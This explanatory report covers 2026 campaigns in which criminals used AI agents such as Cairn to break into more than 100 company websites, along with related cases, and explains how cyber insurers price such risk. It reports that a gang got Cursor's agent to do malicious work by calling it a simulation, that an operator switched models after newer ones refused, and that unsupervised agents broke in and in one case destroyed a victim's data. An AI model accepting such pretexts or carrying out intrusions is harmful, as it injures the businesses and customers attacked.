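# How insurers and security firms responded to the October 2026 AI-agent website breaches

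## What happened in October 2026 and how cyber insurance works

On 19 October 2026, Reuters and NorForge, a Norwegian-led computer security company, reported that a single Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools to plan and carry out a task over many steps. The hacker supplied targets and a short instruction, and the agents did nearly everything else. NorForge estimated that a successful break-in cost about $50.

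Within a week, the insurance trade publications Insurance Journal, Claims Journal and Beinsure had run the story. Their readers include people who sell or handle claims for cyber insurance, which compensates businesses for losses from attacks on their computer systems. If attacks have become this cheap, insurers may face more claims and may have to charge more, cover less or require more of their customers. How much of this happens depends on details of the campaign that the headline figures leave out and on how insurers set prices.

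### How NorForge found the control panels

In September 2026 the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported on a criminal campaign against online marketplaces. Its researchers had recovered the attacker's staging server and found traces of several tools for running AI agents, including Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates many agents on one task. Snorre Fagerland (2026) explained in *Inside Cairn* that this detail caught his eye because such tools often come with a control panel that opens in a web browser, and users often forget to secure it.

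Fagerland, NorForge's principal threat researcher, searched for such panels using commercial services that scan the internet. Most required a login, but a handful of Cairn panels did not, and further scans soon found more. Some were empty, and others looked like demonstrations or the work of legitimate security testers, whose clients' weaknesses were now publicly visible. After excluding these, he judged more than 20 panels likely malicious. Many had targets, language and instructions in common, which linked them to the same few operators.

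Cairn is a general tool. Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja With an Army of AI* (2026), quoting The Verge, repeats the developer's description of it as a "general-purpose problem-solving engine", and Fagerland also thought it inaccurate to call Cairn only a hacking engine. A user opens a "project" by setting a starting point and a goal. The agents then work in cycles, recording what they discover as "facts" and what they decide to do next as "intents". Facts go onto a board that every agent on the project can read, and the human operator can add hints to it. The panel shows the work as a graph running from the starting point to the goal, and marks the project when an agent reaches the goal.

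Fagerland could see the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found, the passwords and access keys they had collected, and whether they had got in. One task also contained the credentials for full control of the attacker's own data store. Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, a Swedish round-up of the coverage, noted that the open panels let NorForge follow the intrusions in real time, and that the campaign came to light only because of the hacker's mistake.

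NorForge could see only the hackers who left their panels open, and it has no way to count those who did not. Fagerland saw financial motives behind all the likely malicious panels and no obvious work by a state, but he added that state hackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, supports his caution. It describes attackers using Cairn against organisations very different from the online shops in NorForge's data. The figure of "more than 20 panels" is therefore a minimum for criminal use of one tool and cannot be used to estimate the total.

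The open panels also put the victims at further risk, because anyone who ran the same searches as NorForge could have copied the secrets in them. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge found hundreds of these secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and that an automated checker classed 11% as still valid. NorForge was working with Reuters to warn the affected organisations and get the panels taken offline. Removal depended on the hosting companies, and some panels stayed reachable during the investigation.

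### The most active operator

Fagerland sorted the activity into clusters. By far the largest, which he labelled AIA0001, used Chinese and ran 14 of the panels, which held more than 1,100 attack projects. He had high confidence that it was malicious. Reuters described the operator as the Chinese-speaking hacker, although a cluster is strictly a pattern of activity, and Fagerland also calls AIA0001 a "group".

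The targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, with some in Canada. As far as Fagerland could tell, the aim was to gain lasting access to online shops and their payment systems and make money from it later. Much of the target assignment also seems to have been automatic. According to one typical task given to the agents, the listed sites were real shops with substantial traffic, and software had already checked that a visitor could place an order. The operator was therefore selecting businesses that take payments. This matters to an insurer because a stolen card number brings costs that a defaced home page does not.

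Other people were using Cairn for crime at the same time, and their activity is easy to confuse with this operator's. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counted at least three hackers or groups abusing the platform for persistent access and financial theft. Of the hackers Fagerland watched, one stole a large amount of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Neither was the Chinese-speaking hacker described in the October reports.

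Gambit's September case can also be confused with the October breaches. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, the September spree led to breaches at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 card records. Colliander, relying on the news site Quartz, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents against up to 100 companies in five days, which is apparently the same case. The language, the tool and the round number resemble October's, but that is not enough to show that one person was behind both. The 600,000 card records belong only to the September case.

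### The figures and what they rest on

The campaign began on 25 September. In roughly the first three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. The operator's instructions were a sketch of preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. These figures come from a Reuters article printed in Claims Journal.

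NorForge's own count for the cluster is a little lower, at over 1,100. The counts probably differ partly because NorForge counted projects, while Reuters counted websites. An operator can put several sites into one project or open several projects against one site. Timing probably explains some of the gap too, since Reuters gave its total as of late in the week before publication, and new panels had been coming online while Fagerland was scanning. Both explanations are inferences, but the gap is too small to change the overall picture of the campaign's scale.

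The figure of "more than 100 companies" needs careful interpretation. The agents recorded their own successes by marking goals as met. Radar Digital reports that NorForge checked some cases directly and found the intruders' access tools on the attacked sites, so at least some of the records are accurate. It also reports that the researchers warned that different groups used different criteria for a finished operation. The agents breached websites, and a company's shop or support page may sit on a server separate from its internal network, so getting into one does not mean getting into the other.

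The 23-hour average covers only projects that reached their goal, and it counts the agents' time rather than the hacker's. A hundred successes at 23 hours each take about 2,300 hours, but three weeks contain only 504. Even without counting the failures, four or five projects must have been running at once on average. A human intruder working alone could not have kept that pace if each site took a full day of continuous work.

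The cost is the weakest of the figures. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of words by which AI providers measure and charge for the text a model reads and writes. That is about $50 per successful breach. According to Radar Digital, NorForge assumed that projects cost about $5 each on average, including failed and interrupted ones, and that about 10% succeeded, so each breached site took about ten projects. But NorForge never saw how many tokens the agents had consumed, and it acknowledged considerable uncertainty. The estimate also leaves out the rented servers and any time the hacker spent choosing targets and setting up the automation.

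The campaign seemed to use both DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of that name, and Claude Code, the coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. It is not clear from the coverage how much of the work each did.

The Reuters text describes one case in which the agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application. They then searched digital records for related systems, found a less obvious one and, by their own report, got into it after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, was impressed and took the campaign as proof that commercially available agents can complete complex intrusions unaided.

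### What the victims and Cairn's author said

Fagerland named no victims and blacked out their details in the screenshots he published. Reuters identified some of them by independently reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity. Its article, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents, a Few Thousand Dollars* (Satter, 2026, reprinted in Insurance Journal), named three: the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

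Deere said that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said that the hacker had reached a standalone site holding only product support information, and that it had contained the threat. Cummins confirmed only that it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website operated by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged that hackers had compromised them, and the other victims listed in the Cairn data did not reply.

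Of more than 100 companies, four acknowledged an incident and a fifth was looking into one. It is unclear why the rest said nothing. Some may not have known about an incident, and others may have been following legal advice. Companies also have an incentive to describe a breach as minor, though SharkNinja's account is specific enough for an outside investigator to check. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. For an insurer, this is the most important gap in the record, because the theft of personal or payment data causes many of the largest costs after a breach.

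Cairn's author, who uses the handle le1xia0, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X, le1xia0 had written that Cairn was a new kind of multi-agent design, that hacking was not its purpose, and that any harmful use went against their intention.

### How the insurance press covered it

Insurance Journal ran the story by Reuters reporter Raphael Satter on 19 October, and Claims Journal ran the same text on 20 October under a slightly different headline. General outlets also ran it, including BNN Bloomberg, whose *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) was labelled a Reuters exclusive. Underwriters who learned of the campaign from the trade press on those two days therefore got the same account as readers of general business news.

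Claims Journal inserted a link into the article to a piece from the day before, headlined "Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up but Small Businesses Slow to Adopt". According to that headline, cyber insurance had been getting cheaper by the time the article about the campaign appeared.

A week later, Beinsure, an online publication on insurance and insurance technology, wrote its own account, *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026). It credits the investigation to NorForge and Reuters and gives the same central figures. It also presents the case as a reason for concern about the cost, speed and accessibility of automated hacking. Its last two headings are about AI attacks in general becoming more common and creating new challenges for corporate security. None of the article's seven headings concerns premiums, policy wording or claims.

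The Reuters text quotes Fagerland, the companies and Cairn's author on the campaign. The coverage includes no comment on it from a named insurer, broker or rating agency. On 16 October, three days before the campaign became public, Insurance Journal featured a story on the view of the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, that AI exclusions could create uncertainty. The industry may still have reacted to the campaign, since insurers and brokers often write to their clients privately, and a claims department that had received a notice from a victim would have no reason to tell a reporter. This report therefore has to infer the link between the campaign and the price or scope of insurance from how such policies work, helped by what insurers have said about AI attacks in general.

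### What a cyber policy pays for

A cyber policy is a contract, usually for one year. The customer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to an overall limit. The insurer pays only after a policy trigger, which is an event that the contract defines, such as unauthorised access to the customer's computer system.

Policies generally divide losses into the insured business's own costs and claims that outsiders bring against it. After a break-in, the business may have to hire specialists to investigate, take legal advice, notify the people whose data the intruder saw, and rebuild its systems. It may also lose sales while it is closed. Many policies also pay for negotiators and, where the law allows, a ransom. Outside claims may come from shoppers who sue over stolen data or a business partner who sues over a breach that spread. A regulator may open an inquiry, and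 a shop that takes cards may face charges under its contracts with the card networks, such as the cost of replacing stolen cards.

The named companies' cases show how much the costs of a breach can vary. If SharkNinja is right that its site held only product support information, its costs would be mainly for investigation and repair, because few outsiders would have grounds for a claim. For a small online shop with an intruder on its payment page, outside claims could cost far more than the repair. In Cummins's case, the site belonged to a supplier's operation, so two companies with separate policies may each have borne part of the loss. None of the three replies, as Reuters reported them, mentions insurance.

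Several clauses determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The retention is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. A sublimit caps what the insurer pays for one kind of loss at less than the policy's overall limit. An exclusion specifies a kind of loss that the policy does not cover.

In an invented example, a shop has a policy with a limit of $1 million, a retention of $25,000 and a sublimit of $100,000 on charges from card networks. A break-in costs it $60,000 for investigation, $40,000 for lawyers and notices, $50,000 in lost sales and $180,000 in card charges, or $330,000 in all. The sublimit caps coverage of the card charges at $100,000, so $250,000 of the loss is covered. If the retention comes off that total, the insurer pays $225,000 and the shop bears $105,000. If the policy excluded card charges, the insurer would pay only $125,000 for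 the same break-in and the shop would bear $205,000.

The number of websites breached is a poor guide to the number of insurance claims. A breach leads to a payment only if the owner has a cyber policy, notices the intrusion, reports it, and has suffered a covered loss larger than the retention. Owners may take a while to notice intrusions in this campaign, because an operator who wants to keep access to a payment system and exploit it later has good reason to avoid attention at first. Some losses from September and October 2026 may therefore not appear for months, if at all.

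### How insurers set the price

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to insure a customer, at what price and on what terms. The underwriter looks at the customer's industry, its size, the data it holds and the state of its defences, and tries to estimate what the customer will cost. That estimate has two parts. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured customer per year. Claim severity is the average amount paid per claim. Multiplied together, they give the expected payment:

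expected payment per customer = claim frequency × claim severity

The premium has to be higher than the expected payment because it also covers staff, brokers' commissions, profit and the cost of keeping money in reserve for bad years. If an insurer plans to spend 60 cents of every premium dollar on claims, it divides the expected payment by 0.6 to get the premium.

Retention changes both parts of the sum, in opposite directions. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 customers suffer 20 losses in a year, and each customer has a retention of $25,000 and a limit higher than any of the losses. The numbers are invented, but a mix of many small losses and a few very large ones is common in insurance.

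| Size of each loss | Losses in the year | Total loss | Customers bear | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 12 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | 6 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $1,080,000 | 2 | $2,160,000 | $50,000 | $2,110,000 |
| All losses | 20 | $3,000,000 | $440,000 | $2,560,000 |

The insurer would pay 20 claims averaging $150,000 without a retention, but pays 8 claims averaging $320,000 with one. Claim frequency falls by 60%, but severity more than doubles, so the insurer's total bill drops by only about 15%. The expected payment is $2,560 per customer. If 60 cents of each premium dollar goes to claims, the premium is about $4,270.

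The table also shows why a rise in attacks need not raise premiums in proportion. If the number of $20,000 losses doubled, customers would lose another $240,000 and the insurer would pay nothing extra. But one more loss of the largest size would cost the insurer $1,055,000, about as much as fourteen more losses of $100,000. An insurer assessing the October campaign would want to know how the hundred-odd breaches divide among loss sizes like these. The public record does not show this, or even whether the hacker took any data.

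Insurance works best when losses are independent, as house fires in different towns mostly are. Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many insured customers at once. Suppose two insurers have 1,000 customers each and every claim costs $150,000, ignoring retentions. The first insurer gets about 20 unrelated claims every year and pays about $3 million. The second gets no claims in 49 years out of 50, but in the remaining year every customer claims and it pays $150 million. Over the long run, both average 20 claims a year. If each charges $5,000 per customer, each collects $5 million a year, and the second insurer is ruined if its bad year comes early. To survive, it must hold a lot of capital or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Its customers pay for this through their premiums.

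Cyber insurers usually worry that many policyholders will have losses at once because they share a dependency, such as software with a flaw or a large hosting company that fails. The October campaign suggests that one operator could also cause many losses at once by attacking a long list of businesses separately but at the same time. On the reported figures, this would cause fewer simultaneous losses than a shared flaw, because each successful breach took the agents most of a day and about nine in ten attempts failed. It is not known how many of the breached companies share an insurer.

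Competition then moves the price away from the calculated premium. In a soft market, insurers lower prices and widen cover to win customers, so an underwriter who charges the full calculated premium may lose the business. The headline that Claims Journal linked to, with rates down and risks up, is consistent with such a market. Prices also adjust slowly because policies run for fixed terms. An insurer that sold a twelve-month policy on 1 September 2026, before the campaign began, will ordinarily have to honour its price and terms until the end of August 2027, whatever it has since learned about AI agents.

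## The case that cheap AI agents change the threat

Criminals who break into websites used to choose between attacking many sites superficially and studying a few closely. A scanning program could try the same few known weaknesses on a million sites, but it couldn't get in if those failed. A skilled intruder could study one company for days, notice what was odd about it and change plans, but that much work was worthwhile only for a valuable target. The strongest form of Snorre Fagerland's view is that AI agents remove this choice, because one person can now give every site on a long list the attention that once took a skilled team. "It's a new world now," he told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted.

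If he is right, insurers could see more frequent claims from customers whom underwriters have treated as low risk. Some businesses have probably stayed safe, whatever the state of their defences, because no competent attacker had a day to spend on them. That protection weakens when a break-in costs about $50. However, a typical task from the campaign, translated by Fagerland, described the targets as shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, which excludes the smallest sellers.

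### Effort, persistence and judgement

The hacker's outline of tactics was under 100 Chinese characters, about two or three English sentences, and left the agents to work out the rest for each site. A human team needs much more management, because someone has to divide up the targets, pass on what colleagues have learned and notice who is stuck. Cairn's shared board does much of this within each project, so the hundredth target takes the operator hardly more effort than the second.

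The agents were also persistent, spending about 2,300 hours on successful break-ins, or more than a year of work at 40 hours a week. This does not show how many people they replaced, because an expert might have found some of the same weaknesses in minutes. But a person attacking a shop by hand may well give up after a fruitless evening, and an obscure weakness can then go unused for years. Sela (2026), director of threat intelligence at Gambit Security, thought in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that most human attackers would be unlikely to sustain the patience, persistence and creativity that AI tools showed in an earlier campaign.

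Judgement is harder to establish. Fagerland's best-known remark on it is "It's not script kiddie stuff." In hackers' slang, a script kiddie is someone who breaks into computers with other people's programs without understanding how they work, and so doesn't know what to try next when a program fails. Fagerland was talking about a single intrusion, in which the agents moved from a large company's main application to a related system, and he did not say the same of the other hundred or so break-ins.

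Gambit's evidence suggests that such adaptation happened repeatedly. In the campaign Sela describes, the software chose its route during each attack, and the techniques mostly differed from victim to victim. A fixed script would have followed much the same steps each time.

The remark is also about the agents' technique, not the hacker's skill. Agents could help capable criminals do far more than before, or let novices do what only experts could. The published cases support the first claim better. The October hacker knew enough to state preferred tactics and apparently built an automated supply of targets. The operator in Gambit's campaign had equipped one agent with 78 sets of attack instructions and asked it pointed technical questions. Neither looks like a beginner. For an insurer, this would mean more attacks from existing criminals, and not necessarily many new ones.

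### How much the agents did alone

Fagerland claims that intrusions ran, in Reuters' words, "from start to finish without human intervention". How well this claim holds up depends on what counts as the start and finish of an attack.

| Step in the October campaign | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to attack online shops in four countries | The hacker |
| Checking that a visitor could place an order | Ordinary browser-automation software |
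| Passing targets to the agents | Apparently an automated feed |
| Setting the goal and the preferred tactics | The hacker |
| Examining a site, choosing a weakness and breaking in | The agents |
| Offering hints partway through | The hacker, if anyone |
| Declaring success | The agents |
| Making money from the access | Apparently left for later |

The phrase fits the break-ins but not the whole crime. Even for the break-ins it needs some care, because an operator can post hints and a finished project does not prove that nobody helped. Close supervision seems unlikely, however, because several projects ran at once, each for most of a day. As for the rest of the crime, a person chose the kind of victim at the beginning, and the hacker seems to have put off the profitable part, which matters most to an insurer.

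This division of labour predates October. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* summarises a 2025 case in which, by Anthropic's account, people selected the targets and AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a small number of those attacks succeeded. The October campaign divided the work between people and AI in a similar way but got into more than 100 companies, so the larger change may be in how often the agents succeed. The comparison is loose because the two sets of targets were different.

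Some criminals still supervise their AI agents more closely. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes attackers who used human-approved AI workflows against an estimated 62 organisations, so attackers evidently do not need fully autonomous agents to reach dozens of targets. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and affiliates are the criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's software.

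### Gambit's ransomware case

In its first relevant investigation, published in August 2026, Gambit found 28 chat sessions between a new ransomware gang, Aur0ra, and an agent in Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX. The chats were on a server that the gang had accidentally exposed to the internet. They ran from 8 April to 21 May, according to *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026). The gang told the agent that the hacking was part of a simulation, and the agent then carried out hundreds of malicious operations.

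The evidence is unusually direct because the chats record what the people asked for and what the agent did. Reuters independently read parts of the chats and identified six of the seven victims, including the Belgian cleaning-products maker Christeyns and the German garage-door manufacturer Teckentrup.

But the chats show that the criminals directed the agent, typing requests such as "Find any working passwords" and waiting for results. They had also already found a way into the victims' networks, a step that took the October agents most of a day. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the agent started work only after the gang had given it credentials or an existing way in. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) likewise describes a gang that supplied stolen credentials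 and let agents move through victims' networks towards full administrative control.

The August case is therefore relevant to what happens after a break-in, but it provides little evidence about whether agents can break in from outside. An agent that can move from a public website into an internal network could turn a small claim into a large one. Nobody has shown that the October hacker's agents did this.

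### Gambit's campaign against retailers

The September case resembles the October campaign much more closely, because both involved short instructions in Chinese, online shops and Cairn. Gambit traced the activity back to July using the operator's staging server, a machine that holds an attacker's tools and stolen material. The operator used three open-source tools: Cairn to break in, Strix to look for weaknesses and Hermes to coordinate the work.

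Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects. Sela counts at least 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees" in those six days, although Reuters later reported 25. The 600,000 or more card records came from two companies, and the attackers planted card-stealing code on five companies' websites. They also gained some access to the assets of a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company. These results are more serious than anything on record for October.

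Gambit found stolen data on the server, confirmed the card-stealing code on live sites or in public scanning records, and read the logs and the agents' own claims. Where it could not check a claim, it relied on the claim and the logs, because the claims it could check had proved accurate. That is reasonable, but the easiest claims to check are probably those where the agents did the most visible damage, and the rest may be less reliable. The operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, so Gambit could examine the state of only 48. Sela calls the findings interim and allows for a few errors, though he expects the true impact to be larger.

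He describes the operation as almost entirely unattended. The server held 1,951 prompts that a human had typed into Hermes over 260 sessions, or seven to eight per session. Most were a few words long. The human used some to launch an attack or set a general next step, and in one asked about a report on a target, "is there anything worth doing here?" Others were about what to do once the agents had got in, including whether a change to a victim's site would stand out. This is light supervision for hundreds of targets, but someone still spent a lot of time at the keyboard, partly on turning access into money.

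The cost evidence is better than NorForge's. A record of the operator's account showed $7,005.71 spent on AI models over four weeks, and Sela estimates a total of $12,000 to $18,000. In the operator's own review, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31.

Gambit's $25 is the cost per company attacked, whether or not the agents got in, while NorForge's $50 is the cost per successful breach. NorForge's cost per attempt was about $5. If each of Gambit's 105 projects had cost $25.46, its 27 breaches would have cost about $100 each. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it mixes scans with attack projects. By either measure, the AI models cost far less than a breach can cost the victim.

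AI agents may be cheap labour, but they are not always obedient. The operator ran Hermes on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused the requests, so safeguards did hinder the operator, though only briefly. In at least one case, the agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data, which a thief who wants lasting access to a shop has no reason to do. Unsupervised agents can evidently cause losses that nobody intended, and an underwriter who judges severity only by the attacker's motive would miss them.

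A more recent case involves the same two tools, Strix and Cairn. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises a study that the security company SOCRadar published on 30 November. SOCRadar found an operator's server open on the internet. Between 17 and 25 November the operator had aimed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate providers. The server held 737,793 different card numbers from three of them, and 400,250 of those cards had not expired. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn agents extracted the cards. Payment processors are a more worrying target for insurers than shops, because each processor serves many merchants and a single breach could lead to claims from several of them.

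### TrendAI's three attackers

TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The servers held tools, target lists, results and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how much AI did in each case, which varied widely.

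One attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The tool split the work among 44 agents, from the first look at a target to the written report. In a short period in October, it ran what TrendAI calls "validation activity" against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Validation tests whether a suspected weakness is real, so these are not confirmed breaches. TrendAI's evidence for automation is that the reports on every organisation used the same format and included an index of evidence, which looks like the output of a structured process rather than one person's notes.

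Another attacker personally planned and led a 24-day operation in August and September, using a language model to plan and write tools faster. In at least one intrusion, this attacker stole business records and email data. The third attacker was experienced, used AI only to help write tools and scripts, and ran an estimated six or more campaigns between January and October. TrendAI found no evidence that any two of the three attackers were the same person, and it does not know which AI models they used.

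Counting "AI attacks" from these servers would give three, but agents ran the attack in only one. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) makes this point about the wave of data leaks in Japan that autumn, arguing that AI plays a part in attacks on Japanese organisations, but not always the same part. TrendAI sees scale, "the ability to try thousands at once", as the real novelty and considers the weaknesses unchanged.

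All of these firms sell protection, so they benefit from alarming findings. NorForge advertises "sovereign AI security", Gambit uses its report to urge companies to adopt "a security stack that matches the AI speed", and Trend Micro sells security software to businesses. Their commercial interest probably influences which cases they publish and how they describe them more than it influences the basic facts, which outsiders can sometimes check, as Reuters did in August and October.

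### The problem of careless attackers

Almost all this evidence comes from attackers who failed to secure their own machines, so a sceptic can fairly object that it describes only careless attackers. This selection could skew the evidence in more than one direction.

The October 2026 breaches probably understate what the best attackers can do. Someone who leaves a control panel open to the internet is unlikely to be the most careful professional. A more disciplined operator with the same agents could presumably do at least as well, though attackers who are better at concealment don't always get better results.

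The same selection probably makes attacks look more automated than they usually are. A researcher who searches for agent control panels will find only people who use agents, so the number of panels found doesn't show what share of all break-ins involves AI. Attackers may also expose themselves by delegating heavily to agents. In the case Unit 42 investigated, the agent accidentally revealed the operation by starting a file server in its own home directory. A person approving every step might have prevented this. Unit 42 concluded that the agent could run an entire attack, but that the campaign it saw had limited impact.

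Large operations are also easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each panel has a 5% chance of being left open. An operator with one panel then has a 5% chance of being found, while an operator with 14, like the October hacker, has about a 51% chance of leaving at least one open. The 51% figure assumes that the panels are independent, which they aren't, since the same person with the same habits sets up all 14. Still, researchers should expect to find the biggest operators first, so it would be a mistake to treat the October hacker as typical.

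GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, a Japanese company that sells security testing, reports in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) that forensic logs first led it to infer that AI was probably behind a series of break-ins. This inference started from the victims and did not depend on an attacker leaving a panel open. The company then examined the attackers' infrastructure and found ARTEX, an autonomous penetration-testing system. The infrastructure had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. GMO later found six more attack servers aimed mainly at Japanese firms, including one that concentrated on insurance and finance. The company stresses that it can speak only for what it observed.

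Organisations with no commercial stake have reached similar conclusions about the spread of these tools. *«Løpsk» KI-verktøy brukes til å utføre cyberangrep i enorm skala* (Knudsen, 2026) reports an FBI warning that malicious actors are using ARTEX to automate attacks around the world. *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports around 1,000 suspected servers since October. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX.

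That is about 40 times the number of malicious panels NorForge found, but far fewer than 1,000 people could be behind the servers. The October hacker alone ran 14 panels, and GMO believes the attackers it followed set up a separate machine for each campaign. A smaller number of attackers would fit Fagerland's claim about how much one person can now do.

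## The case that familiar weaknesses still decide who is breached

An AI agent can try more sites than a person and keep trying for longer, but even a cheap attack needs a weakness to exploit, such as a stolen password or software that the owner has not updated. What NorForge reported about cost is therefore consistent with the view that ordinary upkeep mostly decides which sites are breached.

This argument holds even if the agents are skilled. A capable attacker with 1,200 sites on a list has little reason to spend another day on a well-kept one when the next may have a flaw that its owner could have fixed months ago. Low costs make it easier to move on as well as to persist. If this is right, insurers should expect more claims, mostly from customers whose sites had flaws an underwriter could have found in advance.

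### Stolen passwords and the n0n group

The best-documented case for this view is a study of n0n, a ransomware group that steals data and threatens to publish or destroy it. The security company SOCRadar found a server that an operator tied to n0n had left open to the internet, and captured its contents on 25 and 26 September 2026. Hinton (2026) summarised the 58-page study for the cyber insurance trade in *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In*. The server held 1,719 files, including 829 attack scripts and the code for five versions of the program that n0n uses to lock victims' data.

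SOCRadar used this material to link the operator to at least 23 organisations across 14 countries. Fifteen later appeared on the site where n0n names its victims, and the operator had broken into four more that n0n never listed. For the rest, the files recorded attempts but no outcome. The victims included a US sports retailer, a cloud hosting company and a New York teachers' union. Hinton found no public confirmation from any of them.

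AI did a lot of the work. The operator used opencode, an open-source coding agent, connected to 154 models from seven providers. The agent wrote and debugged hundreds of scripts and fixed bugs in the group's own tools. Spending on AI services had passed $7,216 by 22 October, most of it on models without safety limits. That comes to about $314 for each of the 23 organisations, but the total includes almost four weeks of spending after SOCRadar captured the files, so the figure is not comparable with NorForge's $50 per breach.

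None of this AI work seems to have given the group its initial access. SOCRadar found no code for exploiting software flaws, and every break-in it could trace relied on weak or stolen credentials. In the largest effort, the group tested stolen passwords against 305 devices that let staff connect to a company network from outside. Other break-ins used weak remote-access passwords or a long-lived cloud access key. The cloud host required a second login code but emailed it to a mailbox the group already controlled. SOCRadar concluded that people had directed the operation with AI's support. Another firm, CyberXTron, also found that n0n gets in with passwords stolen by malware, according to SC Media's *New ransomware group n0n escalates threats by targeting backups* (2026).

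SOCRadar could not trace every break-in. Three cloud databases were in a folder that the group had labelled "0-day", a term for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. SOCRadar found no exploit code there and doesn't know how the group got in. The server also shows only part of n0n's activity. By 19 October the group's site listed 93 victims, only 15 of which came from the captured files. Another 38 were maritime, port and logistics companies, which n0n listed all at once. SOCRadar linked at least 21 of these to customers of a single maritime software provider, though the link is unverified. If it is correct, some of these companies could have lost data through their supplier even if their own passwords were strong.

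A familiar weakness can also lead to a very large loss. At the sports retailer, the group used an exposed key to copy data from 40 storage areas, deleted 12 of them along with an archive of bank transactions, and demanded about $2.43 million. SOCRadar could not confirm that any n0n victim had paid.

People ran n0n's attacks, so the case provides little evidence of how an agent gets in when it works alone. JadePuffer, an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out against databases, is a closer example. Securonix's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware for automated database extortion* traces its start to an internet-facing server running an old version of a program, with a known flaw that a later version had fixed. According to UV Cyber's *Threat advisory JADEPUFFER agentic AI threats*, the agent then reached a storage system that still had its default administrator credentials. Although the attacker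 was new, both kinds of mistake were years old. The agent went on to encrypt settings and delete database tables, but it failed to keep the encryption key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data.

### What a steady 1.4% means

Unpatched software is the other familiar fault, and many more flaws are being published. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to VulnCheck, as reported by Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit was still about 1.4%.

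That percentage is less simple than it sounds. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains how VulnCheck calculates it for a given period:

exploited share = flaws newly known to be exploited ÷ flaws newly published

Some of the flaws in the numerator of the 1.4% figure are not in its denominator, because attackers often start to use a flaw months or years after it is published. The figure is therefore not the chance that a flaw published in 2026 will ever be exploited. Nobody can know that chance yet for flaws published in the autumn.

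Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit grows with the total. At a steady 1.4%, if the total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 700 to 1,400. Defenders would have twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with and would have to find them among twice as many harmless ones.

The share seems to have fallen slightly in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's published total. By mid-November 2026 the count was 1,363, already 54% more than in all of 2025. At the same pace, the year would end with about 1,570, or roughly three-quarters more than in 2025. "Twice as many", which assumes a constant share, is therefore somewhat too high for 2026.

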